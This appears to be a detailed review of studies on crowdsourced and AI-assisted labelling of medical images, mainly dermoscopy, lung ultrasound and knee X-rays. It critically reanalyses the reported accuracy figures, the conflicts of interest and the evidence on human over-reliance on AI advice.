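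None of these studies varied the prizes. In a survey of 190 DiagnosUs users reported in *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, 70.5% said they mainly wanted to improve their skills and 19.5% wanted to earn money, so many might play without prizes. *A Review on the Applications of Crowdsourcing in Human Pathology* (2017) mentions one study in which paid participants were more reliable, but paying people for their work is different from paying only the winners. Epping and colleagues also gave the blood-cell task to Mechanical Turk workers, whose uncorrected crowd label was right 82% of the time. Those workers differed from DiagnosUs users in background and received no feedback during the test, so the difference in accuracy can't be attributed to prizes.

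### The company in 2025 and 2026

Centaur Labs grew out of Erik Duhaime's doctoral research at MIT, according to MIT News. The company now also calls itself Centaur.ai and sells datasets and workforce management as well as annotation, according to its job notice *Director of Partnerships*. Customers pay for the contest prizes. The company also offers hourly or per-task contracts to specialists, who use a web portal for complex work such as three-dimensional scans, according to its *Shape the Future of Medicine*. In *Scalable data labeling powered by human expertise*, it claims to collect two million opinions a week.

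Centaur (2026) promises "50,000+ licensed healthcare annotators" in its advertising for a 2026 conference. According to the App Store page for *DiagnosUs*, however, anyone can take part regardless of education, and 50 of the 75 users who gave an occupation in Epping's experiment were students. The advertised figure may include contracted specialists, but a customer who needs licensed clinicians should ask who will label the images.

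The company's researchers helped produce the evidence for the app's accuracy. The declarations in *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Dataset Labeling* (2023), the preprint of the first lung study, list Duhaime as chief executive, Mike Jin as an employee and Chanel Fischetti as a former employee, all three with equity in the company. In the line-drawing study, Duhaime, Jin and Varoon Bashyakarla were employees, and Duhaime and Jin held equity. Duhaime also co-wrote the skin and blood-cell studies, so none of these four studies is an independent test of the app. McNeil and colleagues took one useful precaution by never giving the company the answers to their test images, whereas the experts in the lung studies entered their answers through DiagnosUs itself.

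## Skin lesions judged by a crowd and by dermatologists

The only standard in the lung studies was expert opinion. A surgeon can remove a suspected skin cancer and a pathologist can examine the tissue, so researchers can score both the crowd and the dermatologists against the pathologist's diagnosis.

Dermatologists examine pigmented spots through a dermatoscope, a hand-held magnifier with a light that reveals structures below the skin's surface. In 2018 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) held a contest in which software had to sort 1,511 dermatoscope images into seven types of lesion. Two of the types, melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, are cancers, and a third, actinic keratosis, can become cancer. The other four, including ordinary moles, are harmless. Tissue examination had confirmed the cancers, but the labels for some of the harmless lesions rested on weaker evidence,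 such as expert consensus or two years without visible change.

### The crowd's 78.1%

Duhaime, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Nonexpert crowds outperform expert individuals in diagnostic accuracy*, showed the contest images to users of the DiagnosUs app for two weeks and collected 144,383 opinions. The most frequent answer was right for 78.1% of the test images. Dermatologists with at least ten years' experience had averaged 74.7%.

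Users had 20 seconds to choose one of the seven types and took 8.5 seconds on average. Three-quarters of their answers were on the contest's 10,015 training images. The app showed users the correct type after each of these answers, but gave no feedback on the test images. Prizes totalled $1,750, or just over one cent per answer, but the method also needed a large set of images with known answers. A hospital that already had 10,000 labelled images could train software on them and might not need a crowd.

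Moles made up 60% of the test images, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of performance on the rarer lesions. The table therefore also gives the average sensitivity across the seven lesion types, weighted equally.

| Answers per test image | Accuracy | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.9% | 53.9% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 73.7% |
| All (about 24) | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| None: label every image a mole | 60.1% | 14.3% |

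The 78.2% is slightly higher than the published 78.1%, probably because it excludes answers that exceeded the time limit. A single user's answer was right less often than calling every lesion a mole would have been, but combining users' votes greatly improved the recognition of all types taken together. The votes also separated malignant from benign lesions well, with an AUC of 0.928.

### Where the dermatologists' 74.7% came from

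The 2023 experiment did not give dermatologists a matching test. The dermatologists' figure comes from *Comparison of the accuracy of human readers versus machine-learning algorithms* (Tschandl, Codella and colleagues, 2019), in which 511 readers diagnosed batches of 30 images from the same test set. The 27 experts with more than ten years' experience got an average of 18.78 right, or 62.6%, not 74.7%.

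The mix of lesions might explain the difference. In a training game from the same Vienna group, only nine images in each batch of 30 were moles. Both figures could be correct if the reader study used similar batches, the 74.7% is an estimate for the full test set, and experts did better on moles than on rarer lesions. The crowd scored higher than either figure, but its lead could be as small as three percentage points or as large as 15.

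The smaller lead is also less certain than the reported P value of 0.0014 suggests. That value treats the dermatologists' average of 74.7% as exact and allows only for chance in the crowd's score. The dermatologists' average has a margin of error too, from 70.8% to 78.6%, which includes the crowd's 78.1%. If this range is a 95% confidence interval, the standard error is about 2.0 percentage points for the dermatologists and 1.1 for the crowd. The difference of 3.4 points then has a standard error of about 2.3 points and a P value of about 0.13.

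Each crowd label also combined about 24 answers, while each dermatologist worked alone. Pooling answers improves dermatologists' accuracy too. In *Collective human intelligence outperforms artificial intelligence in a skin lesion classification task*, a majority vote of dermatologists had a sensitivity of 82.4% and a specificity of 76.9%, compared with 77.8% and 73.0% for individual dermatologists. The vote's figures are consistent with a test of only 17 malignant and 13 benign lesions, which is too few to measure the gain precisely.

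Neither group knew the patient's history. Medical Xpress' *Artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of skin lesions is superior to humans* (2019) notes that readers in the earlier study were not told the patient's age, level of risk or how long the lesion had been there. DiagnosUs users also saw only the image. Dermatologists know how to use the missing information and most of the crowd probably didn't, so the result can't show how the two groups would compare in a clinic.

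Software had already done better than both the crowd and the dermatologists. The three best programs in Tschandl's study averaged 25.43 correct answers out of 30, or about 85%. Their lead over the experts shrank from 11.4 to 3.6 percentage points on images from sources not included in the training set. The DiagnosUs users had practised on the same training set, so their accuracy might also drop on images from an unfamiliar clinic. In a study of everyday clinical cases reported by HealthDay (2026), a modern AI model did worse than dermatologists with more than ten years' experience, though it beat readers with less than three.

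### Relying on the best users

The 315 people who gave at least one answer varied widely in accuracy. The average user was right on 42.7% of test images, but 60 people, who tended to be more accurate, supplied 77% of all answers. One person supplied almost 10% of the answers.

For each test image, the answer from the user with the best record on the training images was right 78.0% of the time, about as often as the vote of everyone who had seen the image. But the average sensitivity of these answers was only 69.0%, because the best users missed more of the rare lesions. Combining the answers from the top seven users for each image raised accuracy to 80.3%.

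Weighting each user's answers by their accuracy on the training images gave 79.6%. Among the rules tested that did not use information on how common each lesion was, the most accurate reached 80.5%. It took the top four answers for each image and weighted them using each user's confusion matrix. With seven lesion types, each matrix contains 42 error rates, and weighting by these matrices was less accurate than a simple vote unless users had given more than 500 training answers. Even weighting by overall accuracy made results worse when it was based on five or fewer training answers. A simple vote is therefore a safer starting point with a new crowd.

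Melanoma remained hard to recognise even for the most practised users. The two who gave the most answers each recognised only about 52% of the melanomas among the training images. One mislabelled 9% of moles as melanoma, and the other mislabelled 18% without recognising a larger share of melanomas.

### A game played mostly by doctors

*Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* (Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020) tested pooling on the Vienna group's own platform, DermaChallenge, a game with levels and a leaderboard. It used the same seven lesion types. Experts and non-experts both played, and the statistical comparisons covered only images that both groups had seen, which makes them fairer than a comparison with a figure from another study.

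The researchers simulated groups by drawing answers at random and taking the most common one. The last two columns cover the simpler question of whether a lesion was malignant.

| | Correct type | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One non-expert | 58.6% | 73.1% | 77.4% |
| Four non-experts | 64.9% | 74.6% | 78.0% |
| Eight non-experts | 68.5% | 76.9% | 80.1% |
| One expert | 68.4% | 74.0% | 85.8% |

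Eight non-experts matched one expert in naming the type of lesion. They would wrongly flag about 199 of every 1,000 harmless lesions, compared with 142 for the expert, but would also find about 29 more of every 1,000 cancers. Whether the crowd or the expert is better depends on how one weighs unnecessary biopsies against missed cancers.

Rinner and colleagues counted everyone with ten years or less of dermatoscope experience as a non-expert, and 44% of those who registered were board-certified dermatologists. The non-experts were not lay people, so the result mainly shows that several less experienced doctors together can match one very experienced doctor.

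Shared errors also limit how accurate a group of doctors can be. If each non-expert had a 58.6% chance of being right on every image, and errors were independent and spread evenly across the other six types, a group of eight would be right about 94% of the time. The actual figure was 68.5%. Most of the readers were evidently wrong on some images, and they often chose the same wrong type.

Experts were right 74.1% of the time when they answered at least as fast as their own average, but only 55.6% when they took longer. Rinner and colleagues suggest leaving slow answers out, but doing so didn't help the groups of eight, which scored 68.4% with fast answers alone. Readers probably slow down because an image is difficult. If so, discarding their answers leaves the image just as hard to judge, and sending it to a specialist might work better.

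### Naming features instead of diagnoses

Dermatologists justify a diagnosis of melanoma by pointing to features in the image. Developers want software to do the same, but that requires images with labelled features. In *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, Kentley, Weber and colleagues (2023) asked whether DiagnosUs users could supply the labels.

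The researchers began with 20 specialists and 248 images chosen to show clear examples. Five specialists looked at each image and picked from 31 features. They agreed so poorly on most features that the researchers merged the 31 into nine broader groups, then dropped three of those because agreement was still very poor or there were too few examples.

The remaining six were dots, globules (larger round specks), lines, networks (a grid of pigment), signs of regression (scar-like or speckled areas) and blood vessels. App users judged one feature at a time as present or absent, and gave 139,731 ratings. A group of dermatologists then did the same task in the app. The table gives the median kappa.

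| Feature | Between specialists choosing from 31 features | Between app users | Between dermatologists using the app | App users against the dermatologists' majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Globules | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Lines | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Networks | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Regression | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Vessels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

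For most features, users agreed better with the dermatologists' majority than with one another, because a majority contains fewer individual mistakes. Vessels were the exception. Users agreed closely among themselves, and so did dermatologists, but the two groups agreed less with each other. Users probably made the same mistakes because the tutorial hadn't shown them several of the six forms of vessels.

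Dots and globules were hard to tell apart because a globule is defined as a speck more than 0.1 mm across, and many of the images had no scale. Kentley and colleagues suggest merging the two categories, which may help more than recruiting better annotators.

The agreement with dermatologists probably looks better than it would on new images. The app excluded users who scored below 83% on images for which the first panel had given a clear answer. These images made up 60% to 88% of the 248, depending on the feature, and the app also used them to teach users. Users gave an average of 368 ratings each for globules, so many must have seen the same images repeatedly and could have remembered the answers.

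The last column also compares individual users with the dermatologists' majority, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of a combined crowd label. The study doesn't give the same figure for individual dermatologists, which would show whether 0.71 is good or poor for dots.

### Who was in the "untrained" crowd

A survey suggests that much of the crowd in Kentley's study had medical training, although the study's title calls the crowd untrained. Of the 190 users who described their work, 23 (12%) were physicians, including two dermatologists, 72 (38%) were medical students, and 19 (10%) were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The remaining 76 (40%) chose "other" or "other healthcare student", so at most two-fifths of those who answered had no link to medicine. Kentley and colleagues concede that the crowd can't truly be considered untrained.

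The other skin experiments also drew many people from medicine.

| Experiment | People counted | Background |
|---|---|---|
| ISIC images on DiagnosUs | 315 who gave an answer | 57% medical students, 9% pre-medical students, 10% doctors or nurse practitioners, 10% no medical experience |
| Features on DiagnosUs | 190 who answered the survey | 38% medical students, 12% physicians, 10% nurse practitioners or physician assistants, 40% other |
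| DermaChallenge | 2,497 who registered | 44% dermatologists, 26% dermatology residents, 17% general practitioners |

About 65% of the users in the ISIC experiment reported no dermatology experience. Lay annotators, as the term is used here, include medical students who have never studied skin lesions. But medical students know anatomy and disease terminology, and many join the app to improve their skills, so they may learn from feedback faster than a random member of the public.

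Headcounts also don't show who supplied the answers. In the ISIC experiment, 60 people gave 77% of the answers, so a few dermatologists among them could have had a large influence. Only about 32 people in that crowd said they had no medical experience. To learn whether the public can label skin lesions, researchers would have to report the crowd label from people without medical experience separately.

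### Outlining damaged skin

In the study of chronic graft-versus-host disease, DiagnosUs users judged the extent of skin damage rather than its cause. Doctors track the area of affected skin to see whether treatment is working. This skin may be red, hardened, or darker or paler than the skin around it, and it often has no clear edge.

McNeil and colleagues gave every user eight practice images with a dermatologist's written description of what to look for. Some users then received more frequent feedback, which raised the crowd's Dice score only modestly, from 0.7 to 0.8. In another study, three non-experts had a median Dice score of 0.75 after four months of training. Those three worked alone, while each of the crowd's outlines combined the work of at least five people.

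The effect of feedback is less certain than the 711 test images suggest. The researchers turned each three-dimensional photograph into nine flat images from different angles, so the test images show only 79 areas of skin from 22 patients. Their statistical tests counted each view separately.

The different angles provided a useful test of consistency. In one case, the combined outline from the five best users agreed well with the expert's from two angles but marked no damage at all from a third. Crowds also tended to miss subtle changes. The reported scores cover only images with affected skin, so they don't measure how often users marked healthy skin as damaged.

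The crowd's area error of 9% to 11% and the clinical standard of 19% to 22% measure different things, although McNeil and colleagues conclude that the crowd's figure is better. The clinical figure is the smallest change in the affected share of the whole body, between two assessments, that doctors can distinguish from measurement error. Both assessments contain errors, so by the usual 95% convention this threshold is about 2.8 times the standard error of one assessment. A threshold of 19% to 22% therefore implies a standard error of 7 to 8 percentage points, which gives no reason to think that the crowd was more accurate than clinicians.

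The study also included few patients with darker skin. Of the 36 patients, 32 had one of the three lightest types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by how it reacts to sun. One practice description included advice to compare damaged areas with unaffected skin in the same image, because tones vary between patients. Four darker-skinned patients were too few to establish whether this advice worked equally well for them. Even dermatologists often disagree about whether an area is inflamed or just darker than the skin around it. None of these skin experiments asked users to rate skin tone, so they don't show whether lay people could sort a collection of images by tone to check that software works on all skin tones.

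## Knee X-rays read by school students with an AI assistant

The crowds in the skin studies judged images without help from software. A program that suggests an answer can make lay annotators more accurate but can also lead them to repeat its mistakes. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Márton Baltay and colleagues tested this with Hungarian school students who read knee X-rays. The program clearly seemed to help when the researchers scored the answers against a public collection's labels, but the improvement was smaller and could have been due to chance when they used a radiology panel's grades instead.

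### The scale and its doubtful grade

Osteoarthritis gradually wears away the cartilage in a joint. Cartilage doesn't show up on an X-ray, so doctors look for a narrower gap between the bones, bony spurs (osteophytes), and dense, whiter bone next to the joint (sclerosis). The Kellgren-Lawrence scale combines these signs into five grades, and *Semixup* (2020) describes it as one of the most common scales for judging severity from X-rays.

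| Grade | Typical signs |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Possible spurs, doubtful narrowing of the gap |
| 2 | Definite spurs, possible narrowing |
| 3 | Several spurs, definite narrowing, some sclerosis |
| 4 | Large spurs, marked narrowing, severe sclerosis |

Researchers usually count grades 2 to 4 as osteoarthritis and grade 0 as healthy, which leaves grade 1 in neither group. Whether a knee gets grade 0, 1 or 2 depends largely on whether the reader sees a spur, and small spurs are hard to judge on a flat image. Software has the same difficulty. The program in *Knee-xRAI* (2026) measured the gap between the bones consistently, but its kappa for grading spurs ranged from 0.58 on the inner side of the thigh bone to 0.10 on the outer side.

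### How the experiment worked

Of the 68 students who enrolled, 51 completed both sessions. They were 15 to 18 years old and had no medical training. Each student read the same 50 X-rays twice, 28 days apart, once with the AI assistant and once without. The researchers randomly decided who would use the assistant first. For each image, the student said whether the knee had osteoarthritis and how confident they were.

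In the session with the program, students ticked the signs they could see and gave a first answer before seeing any advice. They then saw the program's answer, its confidence and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it, and could change their answer. The record therefore contains each student's answers from before and after the advice.

The confidence figure may have confused the students. It showed how far the program was from being undecided, so if the program put the chance of osteoarthritis at 60%, the screen showed a confidence of 20%. A student could easily have taken this to mean the program was probably wrong.

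The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study that shares its data. The study's labels classed 25 of the knees as healthy and 25 as having osteoarthritis of grades 2 to 4. The researchers left out grade 1. They trained the program on other images from the same collection. Because a nearly perfect program would have given the students too few mistakes to catch, they picked 50 test images so that it would be right on 35, miss disease on eight and raise a false alarm on seven.

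This selection method came from *Empowering medical data labeling for non-experts with DANNY* (2025), in which Jeon, Hwang and Chen tried to make non-experts more accurate and less likely to over-rely on AI. Baltay and colleagues reproduced the DANNY study's sampling and its fixed mix of program errors, but displayed the program's confidence differently. DANNY used an entropy-based measure of uncertainty, which is highest when a program assigns both answers equal probability.

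### Two sets of labels

Judged against the public labels, students were right 60.4% of the time working alone and 65.3% of the time with the AI assistant (p = 0.002). Sensitivity rose from 67% to 72% and specificity from 54% to 58%.

In a preliminary analysis, however, Baltay and colleagues noticed a pattern of disagreement among the public labels, the students' collective answers and the program on some images. They asked a radiologist and two radiology residents to grade all 50 images without seeing the earlier answers. They also mixed in ten more images, chosen to add more grade 1 knees, so that the readers wouldn't expect every knee to be clearly healthy or diseased. The three readers graded the images separately and then met to settle their disagreements.

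| Public label | Panel: healthy | Panel: grade 1 | Panel: diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (25 images) | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| Diseased (25 images) | 0 | 9 | 16 |

The researchers had tried to exclude doubtful knees, but the panel graded 23 of the 50 as doubtful. On the remaining 27, students were right 78.4% of the time alone and 80.8% with the AI assistant, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.178). Answering "diseased" every time would have scored 77.8%, because 21 of the 27 were diseased.

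Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is a better measure for such an unbalanced set. It rose from 76.4% to 81.0%, which looks more favourable to the program, but most of the increase came from specificity, which the researchers could measure on only six healthy knees.

### Where the improvement came from

After receiving the program's advice, the students changed 184 wrong answers to right ones and 59 right answers to wrong ones, as judged by the public labels. This raised their scores by 4.9 percentage points overall, with a gain of 7.7 points on the 23 images that the panel found doubtful and 2.5 points on the other 27.

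The published counts imply that students' answers on the doubtful images matched the public labels only about 44% of the time before the program's advice and about 51% after it. The program matched those labels on 15 of the 23 images. Much of the apparent benefit therefore came from students moving towards the public label on knees that the radiology panel couldn't call healthy or diseased. This made their answers better only if those labels are right.

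Excluding the doubtful images affected the result more than correcting labels did. The improvement on the other 27 images was not statistically significant even with the public labels (p = 0.087). To test relabelling without losing images, Baltay and colleagues also scored all 50, counting the doubtful knees first as healthy and then as diseased.

| Reference standard | Images | Program alone | Students alone | Students with program | p |
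|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public labels | 50 | 70% | 60.4% | 65.3% | 0.002 |
| Panel, doubtful knees left out | 27 | 78% | 78.4% | 80.8% | 0.178 |
| Panel, doubtful knees counted as healthy | 50 | 70% | about 68% | about 69% | 0.841 |
| Panel, doubtful knees counted as diseased | 50 | 60% | about 62% | about 65% | 0.271 |

The approximate figures, which follow from the published counts and odds ratios, suggest why the program appeared so helpful at first. It was clearly more accurate than the unaided students only when judged by the public labels. By the other three standards, the program and the students were about equally accurate, so following its advice could do little to improve their accuracy.

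The data don't support the idea that the program had learned the public collection's mistakes and passed them on. The panel relabeled five knees from healthy to diseased, and the program had also classified three of those as diseased.

### Measuring over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. Baltay and colleagues counted a case whenever a student's final answer matched a wrong answer from the program, so the count depends on the standard used to judge the program's answers. The table gives these cases as a share of all answers and shows how often students accepted the program's advice when it was wrong.

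| Reference standard | Over-reliance, share of all answers | Wrong advice accepted | Type of mistake accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public labels | 15.6% | 52% | Missed disease and false alarms |
| Panel, doubtful knees left out | 7.8% | 35% | Missed disease only |
| Panel, doubtful knees counted as healthy | 13.9% | 46% | 70% false alarms |
| Panel, doubtful knees counted as diseased | 20.9% | 52% | Missed disease only |

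Over-reliance fell by half between the first two rows. Removing the doubtful images lowered it by 4.2 points, and relabeling the remaining images lowered it by another 3.6. The new labels changed the verdict on only five images. On three, the program's "diseased" was now correct, so students who had agreed with it were right to trust it, while on the other two its "healthy" was now wrong, so students who had agreed with it counted as over-reliant.

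The type of mistake also depended on how the doubtful knees were treated. With them left out, every case of over-reliance was a missed disease, because the program had correctly labelled all six healthy knees and so gave students no false alarms to accept. Missed disease is worrying because nothing prompts anyone to look again at a knee that the program has called healthy. When the doubtful knees counted as healthy, however, most of the accepted mistakes were false alarms. Baltay and colleagues therefore don't treat the type of mistake as a finding about how students behave.

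The measure of over-reliance also counts many cases in which the program misled nobody. By the public labels, there were about 400 cases of over-reliance, but students changed a right answer to a wrong one only 59 times after seeing the advice. In at least 85% of cases, then, the student had already made the same mistake alone, and the program failed to correct it. Counting changed answers would separate these cases from those in which the program misled the student, but only in studies that record an answer before the advice.

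### How far to trust the panel

The panel's grades may be no closer to the truth than the public labels. Before their meeting, the three readers had a kappa of only 0.181 on the five grades and 0.381 on whether the knee was diseased. Their grades were within one of each other on 84% of images, but a difference of one grade can decide whether a knee counts as diseased. Their discussion had no fixed rule, and images with the same three initial grades sometimes received different final grades.

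The panel also gave higher grades on average than the public collection (1.43 compared with 1.22). The panel may have caught disease that the collection's readers missed, or it may have had a lower threshold for seeing spurs. The study had no independent evidence to settle this, such as the protein markers that helped identify cells in the Tilly study.

Public labels for chest X-rays have also raised doubts. *Augmenting chest X-ray datasets with non-expert annotations* (2025) tested agreement on diseases in these images to draw attention to the quality of reference labels. Its non-experts worked without AI advice, and their agreement with experts ranged from moderate to almost perfect. A detector trained on their annotations to find chest drains, which are tubes that remove air or fluid from around the lungs, generalised well to expert labels, though a tube is more clear-cut than a possible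 bone spur.

The knee result is also too imprecise to rule out a real benefit. By the panel's standard, with doubtful knees left out, the program multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.16 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.45). That range includes 1.23, the figure from the public labels. Comparing each student's two scores did show a significant improvement (p = 0.037), as did comparing answers before and after the advice (p = 0.046). The program most likely gives a small benefit, which 27 images are too few to measure well. The main analysis didn't account for the choice of images, so even the significant results may not hold for another set of knees.

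A side result was even less stable. The students had taken a personality test, and more extraverted students were less accurate when scored against the public labels. Against the panel's standard, the association disappeared and its direction reversed. Baltay and colleagues present this as a warning about small studies rather than a finding about extraverts.

If the DANNY study scored its participants against the same public labels, its results may have the same weakness. Baltay and colleagues didn't rescore those results.

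### Combining answers before or after the advice

The knee study scored each student separately and didn't report a combined label, so it doesn't show how accurate the 51 students would have been as a group. Pooling their first answers might have worked better than pooling their final ones, which could share the AI assistant's mistakes.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining independent human and AI judgments instead of showing people the AI's answer. In one experiment it describes, 116 clinicians diagnosed 15 images of skin lesions, first unaided, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with explanations as well. The knee study recorded the data needed to test whether combining independent judgments works with lay annotators, because every student answered before seeing the program's advice.

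### Explanations that persuade lay people

A much larger experiment, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on skin images. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under the title *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*. Lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous, while doctors had the harder task of listing possible diagnoses. Participants saw an AI prediction alone or with similar images, a heatmap or an explanation written by a large language model.

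Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that every kind of AI help made lay people more accurate, mainly on harmless moles. But they improved largely by deferring to the AI, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy by more than right advice raised it, so the help is worthwhile only if the AI is right often enough. For example, if right advice added 10 percentage points and wrong advice took away 20, the AI would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time for lay people to benefit overall.

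Written explanations caused the most deference. They also made lay people more confident in their wrong answers, and lay people found vague explanations more convincing. The people who deferred most had been the least accurate without help. The doctors resisted wrong advice better and did best when given a prediction without an explanation. The two groups had different tasks, so the experiment can't show exactly how much of this difference came from medical training.

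Xu and colleagues also found that when the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its suggestion before making their own judgment. This supports asking readers for their own answer first, as the knee study did. The knee study never showed the advice first, so it didn't measure how much answering first protected the students.

### Practice and warnings

Lay annotators might learn when to distrust a program by using it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* by showing 418 UK adults an AI system's predictions on 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, participants saw a melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. They then rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy.

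The students' trust in the AI assistant didn't become better matched to its performance over the 15 cases. But they never saw the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. DiagnosUs users often saw the right answer, which gave them a much better chance to improve. The researchers also couldn't fit a reliable model of how the match between trust and performance changed over time, so this result is weak evidence that practice doesn't help.

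Before they started, some participants saw that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction. This warning affected their ratings of individual cases inconsistently and had no clear effect on their overall trust in the system. Examples of confident or unconfident predictions made little difference, and which 15 lesions a participant saw mattered much more.

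Ventura and colleagues recorded what participants said about the AI but didn't measure whether they followed its advice. Participants barely distinguished between trusting a prediction and thinking it accurate, as the two ratings had a correlation of 0.87. A person who says they trust a program may still overrule it, so trust ratings can't replace a record of people's answers before and after they see the AI's advice.

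## When combined lay judgments match specialists

The table lists the main experiments that combined several answers into one crowd label. It leaves out the lung nodule and knee X-ray studies, which scored each annotator separately. Percentages are the share of images labelled correctly.

| Task | Images | Answers per image | Annotators | Reference standard | Crowd label | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
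| BioGames: infected cell or not | 7,045 | 20 | Mostly undergraduates | Mostly one expert | 98.8% | Not tested |
| MalariaSpot: mark every parasite | 28 | 22 games | Public | Answer key | Index of 99% | Not tested |
| MalariaSpot Bubbles: one of five species | 114 | 17 or more | Public | DNA test | 80% | Not tested |
| Retinal photographs: normal or abnormal | 1,200 | 10 | Paid workers | Messidor grades | 75.5% | Not tested |
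| Retinal photographs: one of four stages | 19 | 10 | Paid workers | Two surgeons | 58% | Not tested |
| Optic discs: suspicious or not | 127 | 20 | Paid workers | Graders | 47% to 63% | Not tested |
| Tilly: one of three cell types | 8,045 | 16 (median) | Players new to pathology | Two pathologists with protein markers | 82% | 83% (median of 5 answers pooled) |
| Lung ultrasound: one of three labels | 198 | About 41 | App users, many with medical experience | Majority of six experts | 87.9% | 85.0%, or 80.8% without the expert's own vote |
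| Lung ultrasound: draw each B-line | 200 | 5 | App users | Five experts | Dice-H 0.755 | Dice-H 0.643 |
| Skin lesions: one of seven types | 1,511 | About 24 | App users, 57% medical students | Tissue examination for cancers | 78.1% | 74.7% or 62.6% |

In six of the ten rows, no specialist took the test, so even a crowd score of 99% can't show that the crowd matched specialists. The dermatologists' figures come from an earlier study. Only the Tilly study pooled the specialists' answers as well as the crowd's.

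### Five possible conditions

These experiments differ in so many ways that comparing them can rule out a simple explanation but can't prove one.

A crowd can only recognise a sign that is visible in the image, and crowds seem to do well only when a lay person can also judge that sign by comparing it with a few examples. Parasites in a stained cell and the colour of the stain in Cell Slider are easy to see, and crowds judged both well. The rim of an optic disc is just as visible, but most workers called healthy discs suspicious because they didn't know how much healthy rims vary. Tilly's players could see the fibroblasts they mislabelled, but their tutorial hadn't taught them to look at the surrounding tissue.

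Yes-or-no questions make a crowd more accurate. On both retinal photographs and malaria species, crowds did worse when they had more options. However, the crowd failed at the optic disc task, which was also a yes-or-no question. Crowds did match specialists on three cell types and seven kinds of skin lesion, probably because extra options make a task harder for specialists too. The number of options is therefore a better guide to how accurate a crowd will be than to whether it will match a specialist.

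Successful projects often gave participants feedback during training, as BioGames and the lung and skin contests on DiagnosUs did. But Cell Slider's volunteers received none and still judged the stain well. In Cancer Research UK's later experiment, feedback mainly led people to report cancer more often.

As the jury theorem implies, majority vote works when most annotators are right on most images. This condition explains more of the results in the table than the others do. When there are several options, the right answer only has to be the most popular one, so individual answers that were right 57% of the time produced crowd labels that were right 78% of the time for skin lesions. But researchers can't tell from the votes whether most annotators are right.

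Repeating the task with a new crowd doesn't help either. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2021), in *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy*, calculate how often two independent readers with the same accuracy, a, disagree on a yes-or-no question:

2 × a × (1 − a).

Two people who are each right 40% of the time disagree on 48% of images. If 101 such people vote, the majority is right only 2% of the time, so two crowds of this size disagree on just 4% of images and are both wrong on nearly all the rest. In all four runs of the optic disc task, the majority misjudged most of the healthy discs.

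Crowds also tend to match specialists when the specialists disagree with each other. The six lung experts were unanimous on only about half of the test clips, and experienced dermatologists often named the wrong type of lesion. Such disagreement lowers the score of a single specialist, which the crowd has to match, but it doesn't make the crowd more accurate.

### Good crowds and low ceilings

In the lung study, when all six experts chose the same label, that label became the reference standard, so each expert scored 100% on that clip and the crowd could at best tie. The crowd's lead must come from the 94 clips on which the experts disagreed. The published totals imply that the average expert agreed with the standard on about 68% of those clips, and the crowd on at least 74%. These are the clips most likely to have no clear answer, so the lead is weak evidence that the crowd reads ultrasound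 better than an expert.

In Tilly, the pathologists were less accurate than a neural network trained on the marker-based labels. The players matched the pathologists' score, which was fairly low, at least under the game's conditions.

In *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, which used the skin lesion game DermaChallenge, groups of eight non-experts were slightly more accurate than single experts when both answered slowly (59.3% against 55.6%), but less accurate when both answered quickly. The non-experts seem to have matched the experts only when the experts hesitated, although the two sets of slow answers may concern different images.

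On hazy lung nodules, which the radiologist rarely got wrong, the non-medical annotators did far worse than the radiologist. But DiagnosUs users did well on blood cells on which three specialists had agreed, once the researchers had corrected the users' probability estimates. Although no specialist took the blood-cell test, its result is better evidence that a crowd performed well than the lung or Tilly results, because the specialists' agreement makes the reference answers more trustworthy.

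Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by reporting a crowd's accuracy on undisputed images separately. If the crowd does well on those, it can read the images. Matching a single specialist on disputed images is much weaker evidence of that ability, unless a laboratory test provides the correct answers.

### Pooled specialists as the fair comparison

Three of the four rows that include specialists compare a label from several people with one specialist's answer. The DermaChallenge researchers compared groups of eight with single experts because too few experts had seen each image for their answers to be pooled.

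Pooling judgments helps doctors too. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, combined radiologists' independent decisions about whether to recall women for more tests after a mammogram. All three rules they tried, including majority vote, found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than single radiologists did.

*Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2016) found that groups of doctors beat their best member only when the members were similarly accurate. The study tested majority vote and a rule that adopts the most confident doctor's answer. It used more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses by more than 140 doctors, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*. When the doctors' accuracy differed too much, it was better to rely on the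 best doctor alone.

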